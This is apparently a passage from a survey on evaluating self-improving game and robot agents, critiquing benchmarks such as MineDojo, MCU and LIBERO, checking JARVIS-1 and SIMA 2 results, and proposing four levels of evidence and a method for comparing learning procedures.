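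MineDojo has 1,581 tasks that a program can check from the state of the game, such as crafting a gold pickaxe. Another 1,560 are creative tasks with no simple check, such as building a haunted house. The team wrote 216 of these, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with GPT-3. A model called MineCLIP scores attempts at the creative tasks by how well a video of the attempt matches the task description. MineDojo also uses these scores as training rewards, and an agent trained that way would need a different evaluation method for its final test.

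In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that MineDojo's list of creative tasks included duplicates, such as "build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal", and some tasks that even people can't realistically complete, such as designing a transport system for a city. Their own benchmark, Minecraft Universe, has 3,452 basic tasks that a tester can combine.

For each task, GPT-4o writes a starting situation, which the simulator checks. One version of a sheep hunt gives the agent a diamond sword, while a harder one gives it a wooden sword and adds wolves. The agents tested did worse as conditions got harder, even though the goal was the same. A vision-language model scores videos of the agents' attempts on six aspects, including progress, use of materials and recovery from errors. Its scores had 91.5% agreement with human ratings, at about an eighth of the cost.

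A task in the MCU benchmark may begin with diamond ore nearby and an iron pickaxe in the inventory. This tests diamond mining separately from earlier steps such as finding wood. But an agent could do well on such tasks and still be unable to get a diamond when it starts with an empty inventory. JARVIS-1 was tested on tasks from an early version of MCU, but in the diamond tasks it had to find the ore itself.

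LIBERO gives a robot a sequence of tasks to learn and measures how well it retains the earlier ones. Researchers now often use it just to train a policy and report its average success. Han and colleagues cite one method that raised this average from about 94.4% to 99.1%. Such a score leaves little room for improvement and doesn't measure forgetting. It may also overstate how well a policy copes with change. In the VISTA study, the original robot model scored only 11% on LIBERO-PRO, though this was not the model that reached 99.1%.

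*RoboCasa365* (2026) describes 365 everyday tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, with over 2,000 hours of robot data. Training on more data and more varied tasks helped robots learn new tasks, but long tasks remained difficult. Robots that learned tasks in sequence faced substantial trade-offs between gaining new abilities and keeping old ones. The variety of kitchens makes it a good test of whether a skill works in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it doesn't test other kinds of room.

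In all four benchmarks, people or a fixed program supply the test tasks. This is useful for comparing agents, because they all face the same tasks, but it also means a high score can't show that an agent chose its own practice well. Showing that requires the comparison with random and human-written practice.

### JARVIS-1's diamond pickaxe

JARVIS-1's success rate rose from 6.2% at 20 minutes to 12.5% at 60, but longer play alone could explain more than that. If an agent that learned nothing had a 6.2% chance of success in each 20-minute period, its success rate after an hour would be

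$$1-(1-0.062)^3\approx 17.5\%.$$

JARVIS-1's result is lower than that. The runs still going after 20 minutes were probably in harder worlds, so the lower result doesn't mean that the agent got worse as it played. But the agent had already collected tools by then, which should have made success more likely. The rise to 12.5% is therefore no evidence that JARVIS-1 improves during a game. A better test would give one fresh agent the memory from the start of an hour's play and another the memory from the end, then run both for 20 minutes in the same new worlds.

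The time limit for the 6.2% result is also unclear. The main text gives 20 minutes, but the appendix lists the same rate for 692 runs with a limit of 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes at the game's normal speed. With that many runs, the margin of error from chance is under 2 percentage points, so the unclear time limit is a bigger source of uncertainty.

Wang, Cai and colleagues write that JARVIS-1 is up to five times as reliable as VPT, an earlier agent that learned from videos of people playing. At 20 minutes, JARVIS-1's success rate was 6.2% and VPT's was 2.5%, so JARVIS-1's was about 2.5 times as high. At 60 minutes, the rates were 12.5% and 3%, a ratio of about 4. The ratio reaches five only if JARVIS-1's rate at 60 minutes is compared with VPT's at 20.

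The game settings also affect the results. JARVIS-1 played in permanent daylight with no hostile monsters, had night vision and kept its belongings if it died. It also crafted items with direct commands, whereas VPT was designed to use the mouse and keyboard for everything. People who knew where to look for diamonds made the pickaxe within 10 minutes about 12% of the time, while JARVIS-1 needed roughly an hour to reach that rate.

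### SIMA 2's technology tree

In SIMA 2's technology-tree test, which didn't rely on a model judge, people gave the agent its instructions. A person who sees the agent struggling may rephrase an instruction, break it into smaller steps or warn the agent about an obstacle. An instructor who expects the new version to do better may also unintentionally be more patient with it. The gap between the original and retrained agents is probably too large for differences in instruction to explain fully, but the test can't separate the agent's skill from the instructor's.

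A team could fix this by writing the instructions in advance and giving both agents the same ones in perhaps 20 new games each. If the instructor has to adapt the instructions during a game, they shouldn't know which agent is playing. To test whether the agent had learned to plan its own progress, the team could give it only the final goal.

### Four levels of evidence

Han and colleagues, in their October 2026 survey, set out what evidence each meaning of "self-improvement" requires, and add a fourth level for showing that a revised learning procedure works better:

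| Level | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The agent adapts during a task | Feedback changes the current attempt, and the change disappears at the reset |
| L1 | The agent keeps an ability | Experience improves later, independent attempts |
| L2 | The system changes how it learns | The system revises part of its learning procedure and uses the revision in later learning |
| L3 | The revised procedure learns better | From the same starting agent and with equal resources, it produces a larger gain on independent tests |

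In the earlier grasping robot example, changing how the system collects data and using the new method in later training would count as L2. The system would reach L3 only if the new method produced better robots than the old one did.

The levels describe the evidence for a claim, not how capable or independent a system is. A robot with L1 evidence may be far more useful than a simulated robot with L2 evidence. L2 doesn't require the revision to help, since a system can adopt a worse way of learning and keep using it. L0 isn't a label for failure, and Han and colleagues caution against giving it to systems that tried to improve and didn't.

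Whether a change affects an agent's abilities or its learning procedure depends on how the system uses the part that changed. Code that controls how a robot grips a cup is part of its abilities, while code that schedules its practice is part of its learning procedure. A world model is part of the robot's abilities when the robot plans with it, and part of its learning procedure when the robot trains in it.

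### Comparing two learning procedures

Most studies test an agent before and after practice, which can't show whether a revised learning procedure is better than the original. Han and colleagues propose giving both procedures the same starting agent. Let $x_0$ be that agent, φ a learning procedure, B the budget and T a set of held-out tasks. If $J_T$ is the success rate on those tasks, and $U_\varphi^B(x_0)$ is the agent after it has learned with procedure φ on budget B, the gain is

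$$G(\varphi)=J_T\big(U_\varphi^B(x_0)\big)-J_T(x_0).$$

The advantage of the revised procedure, φ′, is the average difference in gain over repeated runs:

$$\Delta G=\mathbb{E}\big[G(\varphi')-G(\varphi)\big].$$

Suppose an agent starts with a 20% success rate and reaches 35% after learning with the original procedure, or 41% after learning with the revised one. The 21-point gain from the starting rate shows that the agent improved, but only the 6-point difference between the two procedures is evidence that the revision helped.

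A 6-point difference is hard to confirm. If each final agent makes 100 test attempts, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. With around 520 attempts each, it falls to 3 points, but even then a true 6-point advantage would be significant at the usual threshold only about half the time.

Those attempts also compare just two agents, each trained in a single period of practice. If repeating the practice typically changed the final success rate by 8 points either way, a team would need about 14 full runs of each procedure to bring the standard error of the difference between them down to 3 points, however thoroughly it tested each agent. This might take a few days in a simulator but months on robots.

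The gains also have to be positive. If the original procedure lowered success from 20% to 10% and the revised one lowered it only to 16%, the difference would again be 6 points in favour of the revision, even though both procedures made the agent worse. Han and colleagues therefore want studies to report each gain as well as the difference.

They recommend running the comparison in two ways. In the first, both procedures receive the same recorded experience, which tests how well each one uses it. In the second, each collects its own experience within the same limits, which also tests how well it chooses what to practise. Suppose the revised procedure leads by 1 point with shared data and by 6 when each collects its own. The revised procedure probably finds better experience. But the 5-point difference doesn't measure this exactly, because a procedure may be especially good at learning from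 the kind of data it collects.

Comparing agents trained on the same data would be the cleaner way to test a change to the training code alone, but it would be a poor test of an agent like SIMA 2, whose task setter is supposed to improve what the agent practises.

The choice of starting agent can also bias the comparison. A revised procedure may work well only with the agent it was developed alongside, so a team should try both procedures on several starting agents. It should include a frozen agent to detect changes in the equipment. The team should also count the time spent finding the revision. If a system needed 500 robot-hours to discover a procedure that saves 10 robot-hours per use, it takes 50 uses to recover that time.

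### Which levels the main systems reach

Applied to the published experiments, these criteria give the following levels:

| System | Level | Main evidence | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | L1 | Its skill library speeds up new tasks in a new world | Rewriting how it chooses tasks or learns skills |
| JARVIS-1 | L1 | Success rises as its memory grows | Changing how it selects or stores experience |
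| SIMA 2 | L1 | It gets further in ASKA after practice | Changing its own task-setting or training rules |
| ENPIRE | L2 | Its agents revise training code and reuse the revisions | Showing that the revised code trains better policies from the same start |

Voyager and JARVIS-1 also provide L0 evidence whenever they repair a plan during a task. The evidence for placing JARVIS-1 at L1 is the weakest of the three, because it practised on its test tasks and stored experience gave no benefit in a stricter Minecraft test.

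SIMA 2 would reach L2 if, for example, it detected that its task setter's instructions led to poor practice, rewrote them, and then used the new version.

The household agent that edited its own weights is also at L1, because people revised its learning procedure. L2 requires the system to make such a revision itself. L3 requires a record showing that it did, since an engineer's improvement could otherwise be mistaken for self-improvement.

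None of these systems has reached L3. ENPIRE is the closest, but its published comparison of one robot with eight measures the benefit of more robots and more agents working together. An L3 test would compare the training code from the beginning of a project with the code from the end, using each to train the same untrained policy for the same number of robot-hours on a task new to both versions.
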